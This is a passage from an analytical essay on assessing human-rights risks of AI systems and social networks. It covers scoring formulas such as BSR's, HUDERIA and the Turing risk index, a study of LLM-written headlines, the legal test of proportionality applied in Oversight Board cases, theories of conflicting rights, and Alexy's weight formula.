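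The top rating for scale, 5, already requires the harm to be irreversible, so a harm that gets it will nearly always get the worst rating for remediability too. An assessor who adds up the ratings therefore counts irreversibility twice. Scope measures the share of the relevant population affected, so a harm to 150 of the 200 people in a village group rates higher than a harm to 500,000 of a network's ten million users. BSR adjusts the scales for each assessment and says scores should not constrain the assessors' professional judgment.

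The same event can also need different severity ratings for different people. Most people would be annoyed or worried if their address appeared online, but for a woman hiding from a violent former partner it could be fatal. BSR pays particular attention to vulnerable groups and looks for four sources of vulnerability: discriminatory laws, discriminatory social customs, circumstances such as poverty or disability, and a need to stay hidden. People who need to stay hidden are especially easy to overlook because complaining might expose them.

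Harms can also grow or spread. BSR gives the example of an image generator that produces a sexist stereotype. One such picture does little damage, but a constant supply could contribute to violence against women. A breach of one right can also lead to a breach of another, as when a chatbot reveals personal data and someone uses the data to find and attack the person. An assessor who treated the leak only as a privacy problem would rate its scale too low.

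### How the formula changes the order

Suppose an auditor of a social network has found two risks. Risk X is that the moderation software misses a post revealing where a woman in hiding lives, and her former partner kills her. Risk Y is that the software wrongly removes harmless posts. Nearly every user experiences this at some point, and an appeal corrects it within a day. The auditor rates both risks on each criterion from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and calls the third criterion "irremediability" so that a high number is always bad.

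| Risk (invented ratings) | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Likelihood | Average severity | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: a hidden address leads to a killing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Y: harmless posts disappear for a day | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.67 | 13.3 |

Ranking by average severity, the mean of the first three ratings, puts X first. Multiplying that average by likelihood puts Y first by a wide margin. The network and its users are the same in both rankings, so the change in the company's priorities comes entirely from the formula.

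A good reason to include likelihood is that almost any product could play some part in someone's death. A company that ranked risks by their worst imaginable outcome would therefore spend its time on far-fetched scenarios while everyday harms continued. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a rough measure of expected harm, which is sensible to minimise if the aim is to reduce total harm.

However, human rights belong to individuals. The woman in hiding has a right to life, and that right still stands even if millions of other people now have fewer problems with their posts. On this view, auditors should rank risks by severity first and use likelihood to choose between harms of similar severity.

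The formula would be a poor measure of expected harm anyway. The numbers only label levels, but the formula treats a killing (5) as two and a half times as grave as losing a post for a day (2). If each level were ten times as grave as the one below it, the killing would be a thousand times as grave. The formula also limits how high an unlikely risk can score. A harm that killed every user would get 5 each for scale, scope and irremediability, but with a likelihood of 1 it would score only 5, well below Y. Risk X would overtake Y only if the auditor raised its likelihood to 4, which on BSR's scale means a chance of at least 70 per cent.

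Even the likelihood rating depends on the period and the number of uses it covers. Suppose one post in 100 million leads to a killing. For a single post, that is about as unlikely as anything an auditor will consider. But if people write a million posts a day, or 365 million a year, the chance of at least one killing in a year is about 97 per cent. The likelihood of X is then 5 and its score is 18.3, which puts it ahead of Y. An auditor should therefore state both the period and the number of uses for each likelihood rating.

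Averaging also causes problems because a wide scope can make up for a lack of gravity. Suppose a shopkeeper who sells through the network wrongly loses her account and misses out on months of income before the company restores the account. An auditor might rate this 4 for scale, 1 for scope and 2 for irremediability, an average of 2.33. Y averages 2.67, so everyone else's day without a post would rank above the loss of her livelihood, even if likelihood were ignored.

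### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a longer procedure for public bodies and companies. HUDERIA is guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is the intergovernmental organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the supporting model, a set of example questions and lists of possible harms, on 25 February 2026. The guidance is not binding, even on states that have joined the Council's treaty on AI.

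The first part of HUDERIA is a context-based risk analysis in four steps.

1. In preliminary scoping, the team describes the system's purpose, its data, where people will use it and how much humans are involved. The team also identifies who may be affected and who is responsible at each stage. For moderation software, this would include the languages it covers and who decides appeals.
2. The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that go with a greater chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. These can lie in the setting, in how developers built the system, or in how an organisation uses it. A history of discrimination in the setting is one example, and poor training of the staff who use the system is another.
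3. In mapping, the team goes through the possible harms for each area of concern and each affected group, and makes a first estimate of their scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scope is broader here than in the Guiding Principles, because it includes how long the effects last.
4. Triage decides what happens next. If the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, the team can stop. If it is incompatible with human rights, the organisation should not build or use it. A system with serious potential harms may need consultation with affected people, a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the harm.

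During triage, the team also asks "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all, such as whether an existing process might solve the problem better or whether the organisation has the staff to manage the risks. If the project goes ahead, the team should plan to avoid harm where possible, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position. Compensation is the least preferred option. The team repeats the analysis as the system and its surroundings change.

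This is a sensible way to organise the work, and triage means that harmless systems need little assessment. But the Council of Europe leaves the method of combining the four variables to the authorities or the project team, suggesting only that it take account of both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. Two teams could therefore follow HUDERIA carefully and rank X and Y in opposite orders.

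Triage also includes judging whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. This is hard to reconcile with the rule in the Guiding Principles that a company cannot offset a failure to respect rights by doing good elsewhere. The separate check for incompatibility with human rights helps, as long as the team does it first and does not pass a system just because its benefits are large.

### The formula in the original proposal

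HUDERIA began as a proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the proposal did include a formula. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, calculated a "risk index number" for each possible harm by adding three scores:

risk index = gravity (1 to 4) + number of people affected (0.5 to 2) + likelihood (1 to 4)

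A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Remediability is considered only at a later stage, when affected people take part in the assessment.

Leslie and colleagues add the scores instead of multiplying them because the levels are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each stands for a multiple of the one before. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. The limits of the bands for the number of people rise tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000 to 1,000,000, but each band adds only half a point, so it takes about a hundred times as many people to make up for one level of gravity. For example, a temporary loss of dignity for five million people gets the same severity score (2 + 2) as a lasting loss for 50,000 (3 + 1).

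This limits how far the number of people affected can outweigh the gravity of a harm. A minor harm cannot score above 3 for severity, however many people it affects, while a catastrophic harm, such as a death, scores at least 4.5. The likelihood score can still put a minor harm above a catastrophic one. A minor harm that is very likely to affect over a million people scores 7 (1 + 2 + 4), which is high risk. A catastrophic harm that is unlikely and would affect only a few people scores 5.5 (4 + 0.5 + 1), which is moderate. If the invented network has more than a million users, this formula ranks Y above X.

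The proposal has some protection against this. The index only helps a team decide how much further work to do, and the later assessment ranks harms by severity and either leaves out probability or considers it second. When a harm gets a moderate or high score despite being rated unlikely, the team should check with experts and stakeholders whether it is unlikely. Risk X would get that check. Some findings also stop a project regardless of the scores, such as finding no legal basis for the system.

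The details of the formula are less convincing. Leslie and colleagues write that a serious harm that is likely to affect up to 10,000 people is high risk, but under their own tables it scores 5.5 (2 + 0.5 + 3), which is moderate. The top band for the number of people affected starts at one million, so on a network with billions of users, a harm to one million of them gets the same score as a harm to everyone.

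### Measuring the risks of AI-written headlines

The ratings in these examples are guesses. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tried to replace some of them with measurements. They chose a task that could endanger rights in a particular setting, designed measures of scale, scope and likelihood for it, and interpreted the results separately for each right. They didn't measure remediability because it depends on the people using the model. For example, a newspaper with careful editors can correct a bad headline that another newspaper would print.

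The task was to write headlines about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Raman and colleagues collected 14 articles published within two days of the debate, each from a different outlet. The outlets were national, international and local, spanned the political spectrum, and included *The Haitian Times*. Newsrooms already used AI to draft headlines, and many readers read only the headline of an article.

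Five models wrote headlines for these articles: Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model received 12 versions of the instruction. The versions varied in whether they mentioned Associated Press style, whether they asked for a summary, and whether they asked for a "clear, unbiased" headline, a "factual, informative" one, or neither. Newer models have since replaced all five.

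Raman and colleagues considered two rights. For access to information, they sorted the headlines by whether and how each one corrected the false claim. Of the headlines, 53.3 per cent corrected it explicitly, for example by saying that Trump "falsely claims" it. Another 28.2 per cent corrected it implicitly, with a word such as "debunked", and 18.5 per cent did not correct it.

Claude failed to correct the claim in 13.8 per cent of its headlines, the lowest rate of any model, and Llama in 24.8 per cent, the highest. But when Claude did fail, it named the targeted ethnic group in 72.8 per cent of cases, more than any other model. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 51.9 per cent. Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude reduced the likelihood and scale of the harm but increased its scope, because its failures more often drew attention to Haitians.

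The 72.8 per cent is a share of Claude's failures, though, and Claude had fewer failures. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 10 per cent of all its headlines both left the claim uncorrected and named the group. For Llama the figure must be between about 13 and 18 per cent, even if it named the group as rarely as GPT-4o did. A Haitian reader would therefore have seen fewer of the worst headlines from Claude than from Llama. An auditor comparing models needs to consider how often they fail together with how they fail.

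To assess the risk to freedom of thought, Raman and colleagues measured whether a model's headline had a different political slant from the original. The models significantly amplified the existing slant in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. Gemini amplified the slant most often, at 5.76 per cent, and Claude least often, at 0.48 per cent. All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did.

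The measurements depend on how reliably people and software can sort headlines into categories. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 120 AI headlines and the 14 originals by hand. Their average agreement was 0.802 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. This strong agreement means the categories are reasonably clear, at least to these two researchers, who designed them together.

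Labelling all the headlines by hand would have taken much longer, so Raman and colleagues used keywords for the full set. The keyword method matched the human labels 78.6 per cent of the time, so it was wrong about one time in five. The best and worst models differed by only 11 percentage points in how often they failed to correct the claim. If the labelling errors affected all the models equally, their ranking would probably stay the same. But a model that debunked the claim in unusual words would score worse than it should.

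Word-based measures also worked less well on the AI headlines than on the journalists'. For political slant, their correlation with human ratings was 0.444 on the AI headlines, compared with 0.853 on the journalists'. Keywords also cannot measure how severe a failure is. Two headlines were both counted as uncorrected, although one said that Trump "Renews Claim" about Haitians eating pets and the other, about a nearby mayor managing a "Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy", did not mention pets.

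The last step, turning measurements into ratings, was a matter of judgment. Raman and colleagues rated the risk to access to information as medium in scale, high in scope and medium in likelihood. They rated the risk to freedom of thought as high in scale, medium in scope and high in likelihood. For both, they rated the chance of remedy as limited. It is hard to see why a failure rate of 18.5 per cent led to a medium likelihood when changes of slant in about 3 per cent of cases contributed to a high one. The frequent mentions of ethnicity explain part of the difference, but Raman and colleagues state no thresholds for converting the numbers into ratings. It is also debatable whether a slanted headline interferes with freedom of thought or just gives people something to disagree with.

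The study measured how often models produced bad headlines, not how often those headlines harmed anyone, which is harder to measure. It also covered only one event in American politics, in English, and Raman and colleagues say that their measures would need substantial adaptation for use elsewhere. The study is mainly useful to auditors as a method for measuring how often a system fails and whom the failures mention, which gives other people figures to check. Auditors still have to judge how severe the failures are, and Raman and colleagues decline to combine everything into a single score.

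### The case for scoring

The strongest practical argument for scores is that they let people compare options. A developer choosing between two designs has to know which is worse for privacy and by how much, and a list of concerns doesn't show this. *Human Rights Impact Assessment and AI* (2022), a chapter by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, proposes an assessment that gives teams measurable and comparable evidence for such choices from the start of a design.

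Laws that impose duties on "high-risk" systems also require someone to decide which systems those are. *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)* (Mantelero and Esposito, 2021) offers a more measurable method, partly because regulators were proposing rules based on risk thresholds, and tests it on case studies.

Scores also make an assessment easier to criticise. If an auditor publishes the formula behind them, critics can see how the auditor weighed the gravity of a harm against the number of people affected, and can find mistakes. That weighing may be hidden if the auditor reports only which risk is the priority.

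*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examined the Canadian government's tool for assessing automated decisions, which adds up points for different features of a project. Effects on fundamental rights could account for at most 20 of the 126 points, while data management accounted for 44. A project could therefore threaten people's rights and still get a modest total. If a project earned at least 80 per cent of the points available for safeguards, the tool cut its risk score by 15 per cent, and Mantelero found no evidence for either percentage.

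He also objects to the Turing proposal's use of absolute numbers of people. If a health system discriminates against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the harm falls in the lowest band even though it affects the whole group. Measuring the share of the group affected, as BSR's scale does, avoids this problem, but it can make a harm to half a million people look small beside a harm to most of a village. An auditor would do well to report both figures.

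### Does one score hide the gravest harms?

Mantelero regards some form of measurement as essential to any impact assessment, but he objects to false precision and to combining ratings into totals. Unlike temperature, discrimination has no units. An assessor can say that one credit-scoring system discriminates more than another and place both on a scale from low to very high. She cannot say that "very high" is four times "low", so multiplying or averaging the levels has no clear meaning.

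Mantelero proposes a separate result for each right in the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires of some organisations. Assessors combine the probability of harm with exposure, the share of the potentially affected group that the harm would reach, to get a level of likelihood. They combine the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it to get a level of severity. They then plot likelihood against severity in a risk matrix, a grid whose cells are coloured by level of risk. He favours four-by-four grids because an even number of levels leaves no middle one for assessors to settle on.

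There is no overall total, because protecting one right does not compensate for violating another. Mantelero argues that a discriminatory credit-scoring system is not acceptable just because it protects personal data well. This seems right, and it is a good reason to reject a tool that combines the results for different rights into one score. A company that must choose between rights should first assess each of them, then choose openly, using the legal test of proportionality.

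Assessing each right separately does not fully answer the objection that a widespread minor harm can outweigh a grave harm to a few people, because both harms may concern the same right. For example, a social network might reveal all its users' birthdays and the location of one woman in hiding, both of which harm privacy. In Mantelero's scheme, the birthday leak would get a higher likelihood because likelihood includes how many people are exposed to the harm, and the ranking of the two risks would depend on the colours in the grid. Using colours instead of numbers rightly makes the result look less precise, but somebody still has to choose the colours. Mantelero accepts this and wants assessors to justify the grid and record their choices.

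Grids also lose information. On BSR's scale, risks with a 12 per cent and a 38 per cent chance both fall in the second level of likelihood, though one is about three times as likely as the other. Risks of 9 and 12 per cent fall in different levels. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge the research on such problems and accept that their own results may be coarse. They answer that the scores are provisional and that a discussion with affected people follows. That is a reasonable defence if the discussion takes place, but a busy company can easily skip it and treat the provisional scores as final.

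Mantelero rejects ranking risks without considering their likelihood, although doing so would prevent an unlikely catastrophe from ranking low. He criticises an assessment model from the Dutch interior ministry for grading interference with rights by its seriousness alone, because without probability the model cannot show how great the risk is.

It may be better to keep the scores but limit what they can decide. The auditor could treat any risk of death or other irreversible injury separately, and require the company to deal with each one or explain why it is too remote to matter. The auditor could then use scores to rank the remaining harms. Risk X would get attention however common Y was, and the company would not have to pretend to know the exact chance of a killing. However, the list of priorities would be longer, and there would be some argument about which risks are remote.

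In the invented example, the company would then have to act on X, most obviously by removing more posts that contain addresses. Some of those extra removals would be mistakes, which would make Y worse. The ranking gives the company a reason to start with the woman in hiding, but it does not set a limit on how many harmless posts the company may take down to protect her.

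## Resolving conflicts with the legal test of proportionality

Human rights lawyers approach that limit through proportionality. They presume that people may speak freely, so anyone who wants to restrict speech has to justify doing so. A network that deleted every street address to protect the woman in hiding would have to show that no milder measure would protect her equally well.

### The three-part test

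Under Article 19(3) of the ICCPR, a state that restricts expression must satisfy three conditions: legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. A restriction that fails any of them breaches the treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee explains what each condition involves.

Legality requires that people can find the rule and tell from it what they may say, and that the rule does not give the officials who enforce it unlimited discretion. A state ban on "harmful content" that left the police to decide what that meant would fail on both counts.

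The aim must come from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. "Rights" here means any internationally recognised human right, so the first ground covers most disputes between users. A state that invokes morals cannot rely on the principles of a single tradition.

Necessity and proportionality has three components:

1. The restriction must be capable of achieving its aim.
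2. It must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve it.
3. Its cost to expression must be in proportion to the interest it protects.

Only the last of these involves weighing one right against another, and many restrictions fail before reaching it. For example, a state might ban advertising in one language to protect another. The Committee would reject the ban if the state could protect that language without restricting anyone's expression. But after a teacher published hostile material about a religious community, the Committee accepted a decision to move the teacher to a non-teaching job because this protected children of that faith in the school district.

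A state that restricts expression must identify a specific threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and that threat. The Committee places particularly high value on debate about politicians and public affairs, so restrictions on that debate need stronger reasons.

The test helps with the address problem from the parking dispute. A rule against posting a private person's home address without consent is clear, protects privacy and safety, and doesn't cover the food bank's notice or the tenants' complaint about their own building. The network could also blank out the neighbour's address and leave up the rest of the woman's post, since she can complain about his parking without telling strangers where he lives. This narrower rule removes most of the conflict, so the network doesn't have to decide whether privacy matters more than free speech. The rule is still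 difficult to enforce, because software can recognise an address much more easily than it can tell whose address it is and whether that person agreed to its publication.

### The duty to prohibit incitement

Article 19(3) permits states to restrict some speech, and Article 20(2) requires them to prohibit by law the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it incites people to discrimination, hostility or violence. States need not make such advocacy a crime, and the prohibition must still pass the three-part test.

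The usual guide to what counts as incitement is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up under the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. It has six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm, including how soon it would occur. Carelessness does not amount to intent, and the speech must have a reasonable probability of leading people to act against the group it targets.

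David Kaye wrote *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2019) as the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the UN on the subject. He argues that the prohibition in Article 20 should now extend to the other groups that human rights law protects, including people targeted for their sexual orientation or gender identity. He adds that someone who shares hateful material to report on it or raise awareness is not advocating hatred. Article 20 therefore does not prohibit the Black woman from posting a screenshot of racist abuse to expose its sender.

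An auditor can use the two articles to check whether a network has left up incitement or removed speech without adequate justification. Most online abuse is nasty but does not amount to incitement, and a network may restrict it if the restriction passes the test.

### From states to companies

The ICCPR binds states, so applying its test to a social network needs some justification. An earlier report to the Human Rights Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018), relied on the UN Guiding Principles and urged networks to write the standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy into their terms of service. Kaye argued that national laws could not provide these standards because networks want common rules for users in many countries. He added that a company that followed human rights law could better resist government demands for censorship.

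Some critics doubt that companies should balance people's rights at all. In his 2019 report, Kaye accepts that companies do not have the same obligations as governments, but argues that they affect speech enough that they must consider the same kinds of question. He cites Facebook's failure to deal with incitement against the Rohingya in Myanmar as an example of what can happen when they do not.

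The test needed some adjustment for companies. A company is in no position to assess threats to national security, so Kaye would let it restrict hate speech on that ground only when a state has issued a lawful order. A company may ban some things that a state could not, such as an ethnic slur on its own, but it should explain the difference in advance. If the speaker or the alleged victim asks, the company should be able to show publicly why the restriction was necessary.

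Companies also have more options than states. A court can fine or imprison a speaker, but a social network can label a post, stop recommending it or cut off its advertising income. Kaye adopts three steps from the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad. A company first looks for ways to protect people without interfering with speech. If it has to interfere, it picks the least intrusive tool and then checks whether that tool works. Companies could easily neglect this last check, although they have the data for it.

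The Oversight Board applies the three-part test in its decisions on Meta's networks. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations. Five-member panels draft the decisions, and a majority of the full Board must approve them.

### Explicit AI images of two women

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerned two posts. The first, on Instagram, showed a nude woman from behind with the recognisable face of an Indian public figure. The account that posted it shared only AI-generated or manipulated images of Indian women. The second, in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a nude woman being groped. She resembled an American public figure named in the caption.

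Meta treated the two women differently. Its software removed the American image because staff had already added an identical copy to a bank of banned images. A user reported the Indian image, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it. The system also closed the user's appeal. Meta took the image down only after the Board chose the case.

The people who posted the images had a right to free expression. One of them told the Board that the aim was to entertain people, not to degrade anyone. The women had rights to privacy, to physical and mental health, and to freedom from discrimination. The discrimination claim rested on the fact that such images mostly target women. A 2023 industry report that the Board cites found that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were sexual and that 99 per cent of the people targeted were women.

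On legality, the Oversight Board found fault with Meta's rule, which banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and was part of the policy on bullying. The Board thought these two users should have understood the rule, but users in general would not. An Indian organisation that helps victims get such images removed had never heard of it and had been reporting the images under other policies. The Board recommended that Meta ban "non-consensual" images instead, refer to manipulated media in general, and move the rule to its policy on sexual exploitation.

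The aim of protecting the women's rights was clearly legitimate, so the outcome depended on whether removal was necessary. In an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, the Board had recommended labels to prevent viewers from being misled. A label would not have helped here, because both images were posted in places that presented them as AI-generated, and the women were harmed by people sharing and viewing the images, whether or not anyone thought they were real. The Board concluded that only removal would protect them. It overturned Meta's original decision to leave up the Indian image and upheld the removal of the American one.

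This reasoning is convincing, and it required very little weighing. Milder measures had already failed, Meta had judged that the images had minimal creative value, and the Board identified no public debate to which they contributed.

The Board also considered the harder question of whether everyone who shared such an image should get a strike, a mark against their account that can lead to suspension. Strikes would make enforcement more effective but would also punish people who did not know that the image was AI-generated or that the woman had not consented. The Board acknowledged this tension and asked Meta to reconsider strikes now that users could sometimes appeal. Even when removing an image is justified, penalizing the user who shared it needs a separate justification, because the penalty restricts them further.

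The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) shows how the result changes when the competing interest is political speech. A user had put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz on a poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber* that shows two men pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the picture, then admitted its mistake and restored it. This was also a manipulated image of real people made without their consent, but it was a joke about candidates for high office, and nobody was undressed.

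In the 2024 decision, the Oversight Board was concerned about private individuals because Meta relied partly on media reports to identify non-consensual images, and the media seldom report on unknown women. In a later case from Latin America, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a reportedly AI-generated video impersonating a woman and called for stronger protection for people who are not public figures.

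### Two videos about gender identity

In the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), the members agreed on which test to apply but on little else. A Facebook video showed a woman confronting a transgender student in the women's bathroom of an American university. The caption called the student a "male student who thinks he's a girl". An Instagram video showed a transgender girl winning a state-level race while some spectators disapproved. It named her, although she was under 18, and called her a boy. The videos had about 43,000 and 140,000 views, respectively. Meta left both up, and a majority of the Board agreed with that decision.

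The person who posted the videos had a right to take part in a political debate, and other users had a right to hear what was said. The student and the athlete had claims to equality, safety and privacy. They also had a claim to free expression, because people who expect abuse may stop speaking. As a child, the athlete was also protected by the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In the bathroom video, the woman filming also said she wanted to feel safe, and the student answered that safety in the bathroom mattered to her too.

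The members applied the Rabat factors to these facts and reached opposite conclusions.

| Factor | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Transgender people face violence, but coarse posts about policy do not incite it by themselves | Violence and discrimination are getting worse, so Meta must take extra care |
| Speaker | Influential and provocative, but with no authority over others | Has a large following and links to earlier harassment and threats |
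| Intent and content | Opinions about bathrooms and sport, with no call to harm anyone | Deliberate attacks on identifiable people, using the stereotype of transgender women as sexual predators |
| Reach | Does not change the assessment | More than 180,000 views and reactions, and hundreds of hateful comments |
| Likelihood of harm | Violence or discrimination was neither likely nor imminent | The posts added to a climate that makes violence more likely, and Meta would be too late if it waited for an attack to be imminent |

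The members disagreed partly about facts, and evidence could in principle show whether posts from this account tend to lead to threats against the people in them. But they also disagreed about how close the link between speech and harm has to be, which more data would not settle. The majority thought Meta could remove political opinion only if harm was likely and fairly immediate. The minority thought it was enough that the speech contributed to a hostile climate.

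I would not expect a better-designed table to settle it either.

The same girl's interests also appeared on both sides. The majority respected her as old enough to make her own choices. They reasoned that she had chosen to enter a high-profile race after earlier media coverage, so she could expect critical comment, and Meta could treat her as a "voluntary public figure" with less protection. The minority thought that a child who runs a race has not chosen fame, particularly when the media are interested in her gender identity, which she cannot control. In their view, the majority's position left her to choose between giving up her sport and putting up with harassment. The minority seem right, because entering a race is weak evidence that she accepted strangers' comments on her sex.

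In the bathroom case, whether Meta found a violation depended on who reported the video. Its bullying policy prohibits claims about a private adult's gender identity, but only if that adult reports the post. Nine other users reported the video, but the student did not. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would have found a violation if she had, but would still have kept the video up as newsworthy after a further review. The Board recommended letting users nominate trusted accounts to report abuse on their behalf.

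Some members of the majority took a middle position. They thought Meta was free to adopt a stricter rule against misgendering if it made the rule clear and enforced it fairly, but that human rights standards did not require one. In their view, two networks could have opposite rules on the same post and both respect human rights. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, a statement on this and other cases decided that day, the Oversight Board attributed such splits to reasonable differences. An auditor applying the test should therefore expect some questions to have more than one defensible answer.

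### Labels, age limits and reduced reach

The availability of a milder measure can change the result of the test, because a social network has no good reason to delete a post if it can protect someone without deleting it. Whether a measure protects someone depends on how the harm happens.

Labels help when people might believe something false, and age limits help when the harm falls on young viewers. A measure that is enough for the audience may not protect the referent. The user who reported the Indian image was worried about teenagers seeing explicit pictures on Instagram. An age limit might have met that concern, but it would not have protected the woman in the picture, because adults would still have seen it.

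Reducing a post's reach is most useful when the harm grows with the number of viewers. The majority in the gender identity case suggested that Meta might remove such posts from recommendations or limit sharing. If this had cut the race video's audience from 140,000 to 10,000, mostly existing followers of the account, fewer strangers would have learned the girl's name, and the account's owner could still have expressed an opinion. But followers of a hostile account may be the people most likely to harass her, so abuse might fall by less than the 93 per cent drop in views. The minority thought that only removal would be adequate. Neither side had evidence from a trial of reduced reach, which Meta could run.

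Milder measures can also be overused. A company that has to justify each deletion may instead reduce the reach of many more posts, particularly if their authors never find out. Kaye wants companies to make such policies clear to users in advance. An auditor should count these restrictions along with the deletions, because hiding a million posts from most of their readers can restrict expression more than deleting a thousand.

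### Do rights really conflict?

Lawyers who apply the test assume that rights can conflict, but philosophers disagree about whether they can and about what happens to the right that loses.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps. A person who has a right to do something may do it even if society as a whole would be somewhat better off if she did not. On this view, a social network could not delete a lawful political post just because most users would enjoy their feeds more without it. The purpose of a right is to protect the individual even when small gains to many other people add up to more than her loss.

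The image of rights as trumps is less helpful when both sides have a right at stake. Dworkin accepted that a government may limit a right to protect another person's competing right, or to avoid consequences far worse than those it accepted when it granted the right. He rejected treating the majority's preferences as a competing right. An auditor can apply this distinction by weighing the neighbour's safety against the woman's freedom to post his address, while leaving out the irritation of people who dislike reading about parking.

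The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "Rights in Conflict" (1989) that conflicts between rights are normal. He understood a right as an interest important enough to put duties on others, and one interest can give rise to many duties. People's interest in not being tortured requires officials to refrain from torture, and also to train the police, investigate complaints and pay for inspections. Officials can always refrain from torturing everyone, but the other duties take time and money, so they can conflict with one another even when they come from the same right.

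Free expression gives the network a duty not to delete harmless posts, but also duties to hear appeals and to stop abusers from driving others away. The network's reviewers can't spend the same hour on both appeals and threats. For Waldron, it makes little sense to rank one right above another in general. The auditor has to compare particular duties, and a serious duty under a usually less urgent right may come before a trivial one under a usually more urgent right.

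Specificationists hold that rights, properly defined, do not conflict. On this view, a person has a right to speak only in certain ways and circumstances, which do not include publishing a private person's address to angry strangers. When the network deletes the address, it takes nothing the woman was entitled to. Rights can then be very hard to override, since each one already contains its exceptions.

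The usual objection to specificationism is that working out the exceptions to a right involves the same comparison of interests under another name. Specificationism could also shift the burden of proof. Article 19 protects expression broadly, including deeply offensive speech, and whoever restricts expression must justify doing so. If the right covered only acceptable speech, the speaker might first have to show that hers was acceptable. Specificationists can answer that their theory concerns what rights are and leaves the burden of proof open. Even so, a company that adopted their language could easily conclude that a post it deleted had never deserved protection and that the deletion needed no explanation.

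The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right whenever she does what the right forbids, and violates it only if she acts wrongly in doing so. In a well-known example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. She infringes the owner's property right but does not violate it, because she was justified, though she still owes the owner for the furniture.

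Specificationists find this last point awkward. If the owner had no right against a freezing hiker, it is unclear why he should be paid. They can reply that he has a separate right to compensation, but Thomson's explanation is simpler and more useful to an auditor. A network may be justified in using software that sometimes deletes harmless posts. If its error rate is reasonable, it can answer the charge that it violated users' rights, but it still owes something to the people whose posts it deletes, such as a notice, a prompt appeal and the return of the post.

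### Alexy's weight formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy (2003) tries to show that the weighing at the end of the test can be rational. Under his "Law of Balancing", the greater the harm to one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades interference as light, moderate or serious. A duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets interferes lightly with a manufacturer's freedom to pursue its trade, whereas a total ban on tobacco would interfere seriously. The warnings are easy to justify because the interference is light and the health risks are grave.

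He also applies the scale to speech. *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine, called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded damages as a serious interference with free expression, because they could discourage the magazine from similar work. "Born Murderer" was one of a series of silly descriptions, which included the federal president as a "born Citizen", so the court judged the harm to the officer to be moderate at most and the damages for it disproportionate. The court let the damages for "cripple" stand because that word seriously humiliated him.

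Alexy's weight formula turns such comparisons into arithmetic:

weight of expression relative to safety = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line concerns expression and the bottom line safety. I₁ is how seriously the restriction would interfere with expression, and I₂ is how seriously safety would suffer without the restriction. W is the abstract weight of each right, apart from the facts of the case. I and W take the values 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). R is the certainty of the factual assumptions, which is 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. Expression prevails if the result is above 1, and safety prevails if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the two rights weigh the same and the decision-maker has discretion.

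Suppose a local journalist posts about a land dispute and names several families. The police warn the network that his posts could lead to attacks on the families, and the network considers closing his account. This would certainly silence him on the network, so the interference with his freedom of expression is 4 and its certainty is 1. The abstract weight of expression is 2. The families' safety has the same abstract weight, and an attack would be equally serious for them, so the interference is also 4. But the police's claim that an attack would follow is only plausible, so its certainty is ½.

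(4 × 2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × ½) = 8 ÷ 4 = 2

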